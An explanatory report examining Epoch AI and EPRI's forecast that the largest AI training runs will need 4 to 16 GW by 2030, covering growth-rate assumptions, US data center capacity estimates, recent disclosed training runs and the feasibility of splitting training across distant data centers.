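# Epoch AI and EPRI's forecast of the power needed to train frontier AI by 2030

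## What the report measured and what it forecast

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) is a white paper on the electric power that companies need to train the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. Its central forecast is that the power drawn by a single training run will rise from 100 to 150 megawatts (MW) in 2025 to 4 to 16 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) by 2030. For comparison, the largest power plant in the United States has a capacity of around 7 GW, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026). *Scaling Intelligence* also forecasts that all AI data centers in the US will together grow from 5 GW to more than 50 GW over the same period.

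Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that collects data on trends in AI, prepared the paper under contract for EPRI, with Joshua You and David Owen as principal investigators. It came out in August 2025. EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, is a nonprofit founded in 1972 that does research with more than 450 companies, many of them electric utilities. Its interest was practical because utilities plan grid investments five to ten years ahead or more, while data center developers ask for a connection within one or two, as EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (2024) had noted. A utility that waits for a developer's application therefore has too little time to build for it. The loads are also large enough to matter locally. The cluster that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built in Memphis drew 5% of the local utility's peak demand.

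### Training runs, power and energy

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is essentially a very large set of numbers. A company trains one by repeatedly feeding text through it and adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions. A training run is all of that computation for one model. It doesn't include the experiments that precede it or inference, which is the use of the finished model to answer requests.

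A recent frontier training run, meaning one among the largest of its day, takes about 10^26 operations. Ostrovsky calculates that everyone on Earth doing one operation per second would need some 400 million years to finish. xAI trained its Grok 3 model on at least 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of that generation, for perhaps 120 days. A single H100 would have taken about 33,000 years. The chips all adjust the same model and must keep exchanging results, so companies have usually put them in one place, although a run can span several sites.

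Power is the rate at which a facility uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over time. A data center drawing 150 MW continuously for 120 days would use 432,000 megawatt-hours of energy, though actual use would be lower because AI servers average around 70% of their rated draw. Epoch forecasts peak power demand, the most a facility can draw with cooling included, because the grid has to be able to deliver that much.

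### The historical trend

OpenAI trained GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, on a cluster drawing about 22 MW. Grok 3, released in February 2025, ran in a data center with a peak capacity of around 150 MW. These are estimates, and Epoch AI's database of models lists lower ones, 19 MW and 110 MW. By either set of estimates, power increased six- or sevenfold in the roughly two years between the releases.

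Developers rarely publish the power draw of a training run, so most figures are estimates based on the hardware. For large clusters, Epoch AI multiplies the rated power of a chip by the number of chips, then by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server, then by a factor for cooling and power conversion. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 MW, or 127 MW with the rest of their servers. Cooling and power conversion add 10 to 30% in a modern AI data center, which brings the total to between 140 and 166 MW. This is consistent with the reported 150 MW. Across the clusters whose owners had published a figure, the calculated and reported values correlated at 0.98.

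The paper contains several growth rates for this history, and a reader who meets them on different pages may take them for contradictions. They come from different samples:

- 2.1-fold a year, for models that were among the ten largest by training compute (the total number of operations) when they came out, over the past 15 years;
- 2.2-fold a year, for the five largest, on a chart that starts in 2018, although the underlying fit uses models going back to 2012;
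- 1.95-fold a year, for the power capacity of the leading AI supercomputers since 2019.

The last of these, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covers machines rather than models. Pilz and colleagues compiled data on more than 500 clusters worldwide, which they estimate hold 10 to 20% of all AI supercomputer capacity. Cluster size is observed directly, which is an advantage, but some of the machines do scientific computing and have never trained a commercial model.

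The three annual growth rates are hard to tell apart statistically. Epoch AI's estimate for the top five is based on 29 models, and its 90% confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.4 includes all three. But the differences compound. Over five years, growth of 1.95-fold a year multiplies power by 28, 2.1-fold by 41 and 2.2-fold by 52. The paper's lower forecast, the historic baseline, uses the 2.2-fold rate.

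### The forecast for a single run

Epoch expects the largest training runs to need 1 to 2 GW of power by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The low end of the range assumes the trend of 2.2-fold growth a year continues, while the high end assumes 2.9-fold growth a year, a rate that comes from a separate calculation based on training compute, chip efficiency and the length of runs.

Sixteen gigawatts would be about 1.2% of all US generating capacity. It would also be four-fifths of the roughly 20 GW that all US data centers together drew on average in 2023, though comparing a peak with an average overstates the single run's share.

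According to the paper, growth rates near the top of the range "are less likely to be achievable". Epoch did not model the limits on power supply in detail, and the researchers were unsure whether even a 10 GW training run would be feasible by 2030, at one site or across several. The range is best read as a forecast of demand, meaning the power developers would want to use if money, chips and electricity remained available.

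### The forecast for all US AI data centers

For the industry as a whole, Epoch assumed there was 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2025, half of it in the US, and projected it forward in four ways.

| Method | Assumed growth per year | World, 2030 | US, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in the stock of installed Nvidia chips, adjusted for efficiency | 64% | 120 GW | 60 GW |
| Estimated limit on how fast chip production can expand | 70% | 140 GW | 70 GW |
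| Capital spending by the big cloud companies, at its 2025 growth rate | 40% | 100 GW | 50 GW |
| The same spending, at the growth rate Bloomberg Intelligence projects | 5% | 60 GW | 30 GW |

The spending methods convert dollars to watts. Roughly half of the $371 billion that Bloomberg expected the cloud companies to invest in AI data centers in 2025 would go on chips. That would buy about 5 million Nvidia B200s, which need 10 GW at 2,000 watts each, including overheads. The growth percentages in those two rows apply to spending, and so to each year's additions rather than to the total. The 100 GW result is doubtful because the figures in Epoch's footnote sum to about 160 GW. The footnote describes a stock of 10 GW, with 14 GW added in 2025 and additions growing 40% a year through 2029.

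"More than 50 GW" is therefore a reasonable middle of these results, not a minimum. It also depends on the US share of the worldwide total, which Epoch set at 50%. Pilz and colleagues found that the US had 75% of the computing performance in their dataset. Applying that share to 100 GW worldwide would give 75 GW in the US.

The paper's headline claim that AI will use "over 5%" of US generation capacity by 2030, which S&P Global repeated, is too high for 50 GW of AI demand. Total capacity is about 1,300 GW, so 50 GW is 3.8%. Passing 5% would take 65 GW, which only the chip production method reaches. In its own summary, Epoch AI writes that 50 GW would "approach" 5%, which is closer but still generous. The claim would be correct for electricity consumption. US data centers used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of national consumption, which implies an average national draw of roughly 460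 GW. Fifty gigawatts of AI capacity running at 70% would average 35 GW, nearly 8% of that.

### From 10 GW to 30 GW

The forecast starts from 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide, a figure that matters as much as the growth rates. Two estimates support it. RAND, a research organization, put world AI capacity at 10.7 GW at the start of 2025. Epoch counted Nvidia and Google chips equivalent to 4 million H100s in mid-2024. At 1,500 watts each, including overheads, these would draw 6 GW, which extrapolates to around 9 GW in 2025. One passage in the paper mistakenly gives 10 GW as the current demand of the US industry alone, which makes the forecast rise to 50 GW look fivefold when it is tenfold.

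In January 2026 Epoch AI published a much higher estimate of about 30 GW for the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch took all the chips sold since 2022 by five manufacturers, assumed they were running at their full rating, and multiplied their power by 2.5 to account for servers, networking, cooling and other infrastructure. The older estimate had used an overhead of about 2.1 and left out Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The newer estimate also counts deliveries. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that delivered chips may wait before they come online, and that the data do not subtract chips that owners have retired.

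Applying the newer method to Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures gives about 7.6 GW for mid-2024, 13.5 GW for the end of 2024 and 22 GW for mid-2025. Counting only Nvidia and Google chips and using the older overhead assumption lowers the mid-2024 figure to 5.8 GW, close to the original estimate of 6 GW. The two estimates therefore roughly agree on those chips and differ mainly in the other chips and overhead they include.

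At the start of 2025, the newer definition adds about 3.5 GW to the 10 GW baseline, and growth during 2025 accounts for the other 16.5 GW of the gap. This split treats the baseline as a figure for January, the date of RAND's estimate. But the white paper appeared in August and presented the US half of the baseline as the level "today". By then the newer method gives more than 22 GW, over twice the baseline.

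Capacity on this measure grew by about 120% in 2025, well above the 64% and 70% a year in Epoch's faster scenarios. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled that year. Because chips are becoming about 40% more efficient annually, that implies a little over twice the electricity. From 30 GW, capacity needs to grow only 35% a year to reach 100 GW by the end of 2029, so the forecast of total capacity now looks low, if anything. Ostrovsky wrote in July 2026 that US data centers alone could reach 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues. EPRI has also raised its projections. In 2024 its highest projection had data centers of every kind using 9.1% of US electricity in 2030, and the range in its *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) is 9 to 17%.

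### How much of the power goes to training

The total does not show how much of the load will come in multi-gigawatt blocks. A large training run needs many networked chips at once, whereas inference can run in many smaller data centers and move between them as the grid allows.

Public evidence on how AI developers divide computing between training and other uses is limited, and some of it is old. OpenAI's projected computing costs for 2024 were $3 billion for training, $2 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. Google researchers reported in 2022 that inference had used 60% of the company's machine learning energy over three years and training 40%. At Facebook in the same year, the split was 70% inference, 20% training and 10% experiments, but that may predate the company's very large language models. Epoch AI describes the current split as roughly equal among training, experiments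 and inference, and declines to predict how it will change. Reasoning models tend to increase inference's share because they do more computation for each answer, but heavier use of a model also gives its developer more reason to spend on training a better one.

Ostrovsky reports that OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai each devoted less than a quarter of their R&D computing spending to final training runs. A company that wants a 4 GW training run in 2030 will therefore probably want a good deal more than 4 GW in total.

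The paper's forecasts for the largest training run and for total AI capacity are hard to reconcile. In early 2025 the largest run drew about 1.5% of the assumed world total of 10 GW. The forecast run of 4 to 16 GW would draw 4 to 16% of the forecast total of 100 GW. Total capacity kept pace in 2025 with the historic trend for single runs, but four more years of 2.2-fold annual growth would take it from 30 GW to about 700 GW, more than half of current US generating capacity. Either the largest runs will use a growing share of the world's AI chips, or they will grow more slowly than Epoch forecast.

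## How compute, chip efficiency and training time produce the forecast

Which of these happens depends mostly on training compute. Epoch's higher forecast begins with the growth of compute and converts it into power.

### The formula

A cluster's power multiplied by its energy efficiency (operations per unit of energy) gives its speed, and speed multiplied by the duration of the run gives training compute. Dividing compute by efficiency and duration therefore gives power. Yearly growth rates follow the same rule:

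growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

EPRI's white paper illustrates the calculation with rounded historical rates. If compute grows 4-fold in a year while chips become 40% more efficient and training runs become 26% longer, power grows by 4 ÷ (1.40 × 1.26), or 2.27-fold. That is close to the 2.2-fold growth Epoch measured directly, although the match partly depends on the choice of data. The 26% comes from a broad set of notable models going back to 2010. Training runs for the ten largest models at any given time have lengthened faster, by about 50% a year since 2018. With that rate and the measured 4.2-fold growth in compute, the formula gives 2.0-fold growth in power.

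For the years to 2030, Epoch kept the historical rate for compute, raised the one for efficiency and lowered the one for duration.

| Input | Historical growth per year | Assumed growth per year to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2-fold | 4.2-fold (3.6 to 4.9) |
| Energy efficiency | 26 to 40% | 33 to 52% |
| Training duration | 26 to 50% | 10 to 20% |

The middle values imply that power grows 2.57-fold a year. Combining the extreme values gives a range of 2.0 to 3.3, but all three inputs are unlikely to be extreme at once. Epoch therefore ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each input and applies the formula. The median result was 2.6-fold, and 80% of results fell between 2.2 and 2.9. Most of the increase over the historical rate comes from the assumption that training runs will lengthen more slowly than before.

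The simulation used log-normal distributions, in which the logarithm of a value follows a bell curve. The result is easy to check by hand because the variances of independent logarithms add. Treating each assumed range as a 90% interval reproduces the range of 2.2 to 2.9. In this calculation, compute accounts for about four-fifths of the variance, so errors in the other two inputs matter much less.

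### From growth rates to gigawatts

Epoch also needed a starting point. It fitted a trend to the power of models that ranked among the five largest by compute, then raised the line to about the 80th percentile of the scatter around it, to approximate the largest run. The line reaches about 80 MW at the start of 2025, roughly half of Grok 3's 150 MW. Five years of growth from there gives:

- 4.1 GW at 2.2-fold a year;
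- 9.5 GW at 2.6-fold;
- 16.4 GW at 2.9-fold.

The headline range of 4 to 16 GW is therefore a forecast for the start of 2030. The paper describes the baseline as "around 100 MW", but a baseline of exactly 100 MW would give a range of 5 to 21 GW, and Grok 3's 150 MW would give 8 to 31 GW.

Small changes in the annual growth rate have large effects by 2030. If power exactly doubled each year, the largest run would need 2.6 GW, well below the bottom of the range. The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values. With every input at its middle value, the result is 9.0 GW.

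| Input varied | Growth per year | Power at the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.6- to 4.9-fold | 4.2 to 19.4 GW |
| Energy efficiency | 52% down to 33% | 6.4 to 12.5 GW |
| Training duration | 20% down to 10% | 7.2 to 11.2 GW |

If compute grew 3-fold a year, which is outside Epoch's range, the figure would fall to about 1.7 GW, and if it grew 5-fold a year, the figure would rise to 21 GW.

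### Energy efficiency

The lower efficiency figure, 33% a year, is the average of two estimates. Across nine widely used AI chips since 2019, operations per watt improved by 40% a year, with a confidence interval of 30 to 60%. Hobbhahn and colleagues found an improvement of 26% a year in a 2023 study of 47 graphics chips. Their larger sample makes the estimate statistically firmer, but it may be less representative of the chips that frontier developers buy. Recent chips are consistent with both estimates. Nvidia's B200 performs about 60% more operations per watt than the H100 of two years earlier, or about 27% a year, while Google's sixth-generation chip improved on its predecessor by 67% in just over a year. Physical limits on efficiency are too distant to matter by 2030.

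The higher figure, 52%, adds a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which stores each number with fewer digits and lets a chip do about twice as many operations for the same power. Spread over five years, that doubling adds 15% a year. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already trained a model partly in 8-bit form. The gain could be smaller in practice, because less precise numbers can harm training or leave chips less fully used. It could also be larger. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov puts the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips at 4.4 times their 16-bit speed.

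Past gains suggest that Epoch's assumed range for efficiency growth is cautious. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports a 12-fold gain from hardware efficiency and an 8-fold gain from lower precision over the past ten years. Together these amount to 58% a year, which is above the top of the range. Continuing at that pace would reduce the middle forecast from 9.0 to 5.3 GW, but developers can't keep lowering numerical precision indefinitely.

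The forecast also leaves out utilization, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves, which is typically 30 to 40%. Epoch AI found that utilization rose about 1.1-fold a year among 22 models with data, though the confidence interval includes zero growth. Five years of growth at that rate would cut the power needed by 38%. Improvements in cooling and power conversion would save less, because these add only about 10% to the load at Google's data centers.

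### Training duration

GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, and Meta's Llama 405B took 90. The longest disclosed training run for a recent large model was 180 days, for Falcon-180B. Epoch expected training times to grow more slowly in future because a long run commits its developer to aging technology. A competitor that starts later can use better chips and algorithms and still finish on the same day.

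This argument implies a maximum sensible length for a training run. Suppose that chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g*. A run of *T* years that must finish on a fixed date uses technology that is *T* years old by then, so its useful output is proportional to *T* × e^(−*gT*). This is greatest when *T* = 1/*g*, so a run longer than that is worse than one started later.

Sevilla and colleagues put the limit on training time at 14 to 15 months in 2022. Epoch AI later updated the inputs, with algorithms improving 3-fold a year and computing power per dollar growing 1.35-fold. The combined rate is about 4-fold a year, which makes *g* 1.4 and the limit 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6 to 14 months. Training times for frontier language models have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and at that rate would reach the limit around May 2027.

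The assumed slowdown is therefore plausible. Starting from 100 days, growth of 10 to 20% a year leads to runs of 160 to 250 days by 2030, the longest of which are just under the limit of about 260 days. Competition may keep runs shorter, since the leading companies release new models every few months. Faster progress in algorithms would also shorten them, because the limit drops below six months if algorithms improve 6-fold a year, the top of Epoch AI's interval.

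### Training compute

The case for continued growth in compute rests on how steady that growth has been. Compute has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, despite large changes in how developers build models. Epoch AI found growth of 4- to 5-fold a year in each group it examined, including notable models, frontier models and the top models of leading companies. Developers have kept scaling because larger training runs have predictably produced better models, a pattern described by scaling laws.

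Cost is the clearest reason to expect a slowdown. The cost of training frontier models has grown 2.4-fold a year, and xAI's Memphis cluster cost an estimated $7 billion. At that rate, a cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Epoch expected 4-fold annual growth in training compute to end "almost certainly by the 2030s", though it was unsure exactly when.

Reasoning models raise a different doubt. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict large amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning to reward successful answers. Reasoning models depend heavily on the second stage, so they can improve without a larger pretraining run. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's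 internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at prediction than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on the same index, compared with 149 for o3.

Epoch answered that reinforcement learning also improves with more compute, so total training compute could keep growing even if pretraining stalled. It also noted that a better-trained model needs less inference for the same work. Both points support continued growth in compute, but not at a rate as high as 4.2-fold.

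Better algorithms could slow growth too, by letting developers reach the same result with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year. DeepSeek matched or surpassed Llama 405B with about a tenth of the compute, on a cluster drawing around 3 MW. Historically, developers have used such savings to build better models, and the large US cloud companies all announced higher AI investment for 2025 after DeepSeek's success. Davidson (2026) adds in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help more in larger runs, which preserves the incentive to scale. But if smaller runs are good enough to compete, a company can also use its chips to run more experiments or serve more users.

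### The inputs affect one another

The simulation draws its three values independently, though Epoch acknowledged that they are linked in reality, since compute depends partly on training duration. When runs stop getting longer, a developer can either enlarge its cluster faster to keep compute growing 4.2-fold a year, as the simulation assumes, or keep enlarging it at the usual pace and accept slower growth in compute. In the second case, with power growing 2.2-fold a year and the other inputs at their middle values, compute would grow 3.6-fold a year.

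The second response seems more likely as clusters become harder to build. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in compute since 2018 to longer runs, and has warned that compute could grow more slowly after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. The paper therefore also includes the historic baseline, which requires no assumption about duration.

Efficiency has a similar problem, because a company with better chips may still use all the electricity it has if power is scarce, and train a larger model. Epoch defends the formula by arguing that compute has grown steadily despite many changes in hardware, possibly because larger models also need more data and preliminary experiments, which take time to prepare. This is a reasonable argument for a central estimate, but it does not justify reading 2.2 to 2.9 as the full range of possible outcomes, because the simulation has no scenario in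 which a limit on one input changes the others.

### What developers trained in 2025 and 2026

Public data on recent runs are sparse and mixed. As of September 2026, the largest run in Epoch AI's records was xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. At 4.2-fold growth a year, there should have been a larger run by then, but it may have gone unrecorded because developers usually keep these figures secret. Epoch AI (2026) still put the growth of compute for frontier language models at 5-fold a year in November, but that estimate covers the whole period since 2020, so it would be slow to reflect a recent change.

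Anthropic broke with the usual secrecy on December 4, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to backslashN, the count includes reinforcement learning.

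A training run of 10^26 operations needs little power compared with the largest runs in the forecast. An H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. At 35% utilization, it completes about 3 × 10^21 in 100 days, so the run would take about 33,000 H100s. At 1,500 watts each, including overheads, they would draw 50 MW. Finishing in 50 days would take 100 MW, while using newer B200s for 100 days would take about 30 MW. The forecast implies 390 to 670 MW for the largest run at the start of 2027. The H100 run would reach the low end of that range only if it finished in 13 days.

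The disclosure is more surprising given Anthropic's earlier expectations. In early 2025 the company told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model either, but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). At about the same time, it predicted that frontier training would require 5 GW clusters by 2027. Its spending on computing has since grown about 4-fold a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A company's total computing can evidently grow rapidly without each training run growing as fast.

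Anthropic's statement covers most of its own models, but the forecast concerns the largest training run anywhere. Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded 10^26 FLOPs. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, but its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that it cannot see their figures, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

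OpenAI appears to have trained a model at least ten times larger. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 operations for GPT-6 Astra. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed compute on that scale in 2025 to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models. By the same arithmetic, a 100-day run of 10^27 operations would draw about 500 MW on H100s or 300 MW on B200s. The forecast implies 330 to 540 MW for October 2026, when the Times published its figure, so such a run would roughly match the forecast.

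Compute has grown more slowly than the forecast assumes. GPT-6 Astra used about 50 times as many operations as GPT-4, or 3-fold growth a year, but only 2.5 times as many as Grok 3. At 4.2-fold a year, the increase over Grok 3 by October 2026 would have been 11-fold. The power estimate is still close to the forecast because Epoch's fitted line started at 80 MW, when the largest actual run already drew about 150 MW. The largest runs are no longer ahead of that line, so to reach even 4 GW by 2030 they will have to grow at least as fast as the historical trend.

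## Splitting one training run across distant data centers

The forecast of 4 to 16 GW is for a single training run. If several data centers can train one model together, a 10 GW run could use ten sites of 1 GW each, and no utility would have to deliver 10 GW to one place. How much this helps depends on the distance between the sites. Data centers a few miles apart have separate grid connections but may share a utility, while data centers in different states can draw on different regional grids.

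EPRI's white paper cites two examples from Google as evidence that a training run can be split across distant data centers. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.5 on several groups of 4,096 chips in multiple data centers. Jeff Dean, who helps lead Gemini, later said the data centers were in different metropolitan areas, though the distance between them is unclear. Google has also reportedly built training clusters spread over 15 to 50 miles. The paper's summary describes synchronization over that range as "demonstrated", but its main text says only that Google has built the clusters. *Multi-Datacenter Training*, a 2024 industry analysis by SemiAnalysis, suggested that Google could link its sites in Ohio, Iowa and Nebraska to train a single model with several gigawatts of power.

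Epoch AI and EPRI caution that longer distances cause longer delays, which make training less efficient, and that the sites need a lot of new fiber-optic cable. They also ask why companies still plan enormous campuses if they can split a run, and suggest that the companies may still have good sites left.

### Data parallelism

Training adjusts a model's numbers, or parameters, in many small updates. For each update the chips process a batch of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculate a gradient. The gradient gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would improve the model's predictions. Data parallelism divides this work among sites:

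1. Each site holds a full copy of the model and takes a share of the batch in proportion to its computing capacity.
2. It calculates a gradient from its own share.
3. The sites exchange their gradients and combine them.
4. Every site applies the combined gradient to its copy, so the copies stay identical, and the next batch begins.

Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one site had processed the whole batch. Each update takes longer, though, because the sites have to exchange a gradient as large as the model. Other ways of dividing the work, such as splitting individual matrix multiplications among chips, need much more frequent communication, so developers use them only within a site.

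### Epoch AI's design for a 10 GW run

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, from October 2025, describes a hypothetical network of data centers next to 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern US, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km ring of fiber would connect the data centers. Ten gigawatts would power about 51,000 server racks holding 3.7 million chips. In 100 days, these chips could do 5 × 10^28 operations, 100 times as many as training Grok 4 took.

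Epoch AI imagined spending all of this on pretraining a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of which are active for any one token. The model would train on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, which takes 1.8 million updates. Finishing in 100 days would leave about 4.8 seconds for each update.

The exchange has to fit into a small part of those 4.8 seconds. Each site passes pieces of the gradient to its neighbors in both directions, and one trip around the ring completes the exchange. Light in fiber takes 5 microseconds per kilometer, or 24 milliseconds (ms) for the whole ring. The gradient is 72 trillion numbers of 16 bits each, or 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits), which takes about 190 ms to send over links of 6 petabits per second. The exchange therefore takes around 220 ms in total, so the run would take at most 5% longer even if every chip sat idle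 during every exchange.

The network's capacity of six petabits per second would be 30 times that of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for laying fiber and $120 million for switches, compared with some $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers.

That estimate probably leaves out the largest item, the optical transceivers, which don't appear in Epoch AI's list of costs. Each link would carry about 7,500 channels of 800 gigabits per second, and each channel needs a transceiver at both ends, so the ring would need 345,000 of them. At an assumed $10,000 each, they would add $3.5 billion, which is several times the original estimate but only 1.4% of the cost of buildings and servers. The network would therefore still be affordable even if the original estimate is several times too low.

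### Which assumptions matter

The design depends most on batch size. Larger batches mean fewer updates and so fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size, the critical batch size, adding tokens to a batch brings little benefit. Epoch AI took its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from research by Bergsma and colleagues, who found that the critical size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. That figure is a long extrapolation, since DeepSeek's V3 model, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, used batches of at most 63 million. Applying the square-root rule to V3's figures gives about 730 million tokens for the 10 GW run. The next table shows how much time the exchanges would add at each batch size if communication and computation did not overlap.

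| Batch size | Time per update | Added training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion tokens | 4.8 seconds | 5% |
| 730 million tokens | 3.2 seconds | 7% |
| 63 million tokens | 0.27 seconds | 81% |

In the last case more bandwidth would not be enough, because the 24 ms of signal delay alone would add 9%.

The ratio of training data to model size matters less. Epoch AI assumed 500 training tokens per active parameter, in line with recent open models. The usual rule for getting the best model from a given amount of compute is about 20 tokens per parameter. With the same compute, that would mean training a model five times larger on a fifth of the data. Each exchange would then take about one second out of every 10.6, roughly doubling the overhead to 9%.

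Chips calculate the gradient one layer at a time, starting from the last, so a site can send the first results while it works on the rest. This overlap can reduce the time chips spend waiting, but the 5% figure assumes that no site does it.

The effect on reliability is harder to judge, but most of the problem comes from the number of chips rather than the distance between them. If each of 3.7 million chips failed once a year, there would be a failure every 8.5 seconds, or one for about every two updates, and a single 10 GW campus would have the same problem. Splitting the run does add links that can fail, and in data parallelism every site has to wait for the slowest one.

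The sites are the least realistic part, as Epoch AI acknowledged, because these particular plants are unlikely to have that much spare capacity. Even if they did, the total would be 10.03 GW, which leaves almost nothing in reserve. Judging by their coordinates, two of the plants in Georgia are within about a kilometer of each other, as are two in New Jersey, so each pair would put more than 800 MW on its local grid. A fiber ring through many states would also need approval from many authorities, and Epoch AI estimated what the network would cost but not how long it would take to build.

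Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer large single sites while they can get them. One campus is simpler to run and can use any future training method, including those that need too much communication for distant sites. Utilities can connect smaller sites sooner and at less financial risk. Epoch AI expects single sites of up to about 1 GW, and linked sites for training runs above 10 GW. That leaves open what developers would do between 1 and 10 GW, where much of the forecast for 2030 lies.

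### What companies have done

NVIDIA has published the clearest test of ordinary data parallelism over a long distance. Its engineers trained Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 chips, first in one data center and then split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km apart. The split run was over 96% as fast as the single-site run. To reduce long-distance traffic, the chips combined gradients within each data center before exchanging the results between the two. They sent the results in chunks while other computation continued. NVIDIA reported only speed, not model quality, but there is little reason to expect a worse model because the sites still synchronized at every update.

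If the test's chips were H100s, they would have drawn about 5 MW, one two-thousandth of the power in Epoch AI's design. The measured round trip took 21 ms, about twice the 10 ms expected for 1,000 km of fiber in each direction. Real cable routes are longer than straight lines, and equipment adds delay. Doubling the delay in Epoch AI's ring would raise the overhead to only about 5%, because bandwidth accounts for most of the exchange time.

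Frontier developers have also used several data centers, but they mostly haven't said how far apart these were. *Multicluster training*, a page of technical notes, reports that OpenAI confirmed training GPT-4.5 on multiple clusters. The notes also quote an OpenAI paper that describes large jobs as filling most of one data center, or several "in the same grid". Using several data centers on the same grid would get around the limits of a single site but not a regional power shortage. Epoch AI suspects that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in two to four neighboring buildings, drawing between 20 and 200 MW in total.

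Microsoft has built for much longer distances. Its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network with 120,000 miles of new and repurposed fiber, and cites the availability of land and power as the reason for spreading out. Atlanta began operating in October 2025, and Microsoft (2026) announced in June that Wisconsin was fully operational. Epoch AI estimates their IT power, which excludes cooling, at 369 MW for Wisconsin (*Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*) and 636 MW for Atlanta (*Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*). Together they could support a run of about 1 GW.

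Microsoft's network looks adequate for a 1 GW run. In 2025 the company put its capacity at up to 400 terabits per second, a fifteenth of what each link in Epoch AI's ring would carry, but a 1 GW run would also train a smaller model. Scaling Epoch AI's design down to 1 GW gives a model with 23 trillion parameters and 8.5 seconds per update. If the full 400 terabits per second were available between the two sites, each exchange would take 0.9 seconds, adding 11% to the time per update if none of it overlapped with computation. When Microsoft announced the link, its Azure technology chief, Mark Russinovich, said of training across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet", and the company has not named a model that it trained across both sites.

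Google has made similar statements. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*, wrote that its new network can connect 134,000 of its TPU chips in one data center and more than a million across several sites. Koley and Singh (2026), in *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks*, explained that Google spreads AI work across campuses to overcome the power limits of any single one, since data is much easier to move than electricity. These statements describe what the equipment can do and don't report a million-chip training run.

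### Communicating less often

Another approach is to exchange results less often, which makes dedicated fiber unnecessary. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many updates between exchanges. The sites then average how much their copies have changed from the shared starting point and use that average to update the shared model. With 500 updates between exchanges, the sites need 500 times less communication.

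Unlike ordinary data parallelism, this changes the training itself, because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates, based on a study by Charles and colleagues, that going from one site to eight is equivalent to using 1.5 times less compute. Extending that pattern to 23 sites gives a factor of about 1.8, so a 10 GW run would achieve what a 5.5 GW run could at a single site. For a company that can afford fiber, this loss would be much worse than a 5% delay.

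More recent results are better. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, let each group of chips continue without waiting for the others. A central program collects pieces of the model from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, and sends back the merged version. The researchers also average the size and direction of the groups' changes separately. Different groups tend to change the model in nearly perpendicular directions, so a plain average shrinks as the number of groups grows.

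With eight groups, a 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% under data parallelism. The gap is no larger than the variation among the paper's data-parallel runs. Models of up to 9 billion parameters also performed about as well as they did under data parallelism. In simulations of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, the method kept 88% of the cluster's time productive, compared with 58% for a conventional run that could continue without failed chips. It also worked with chips of different generations and with groups that joined only part of the time.

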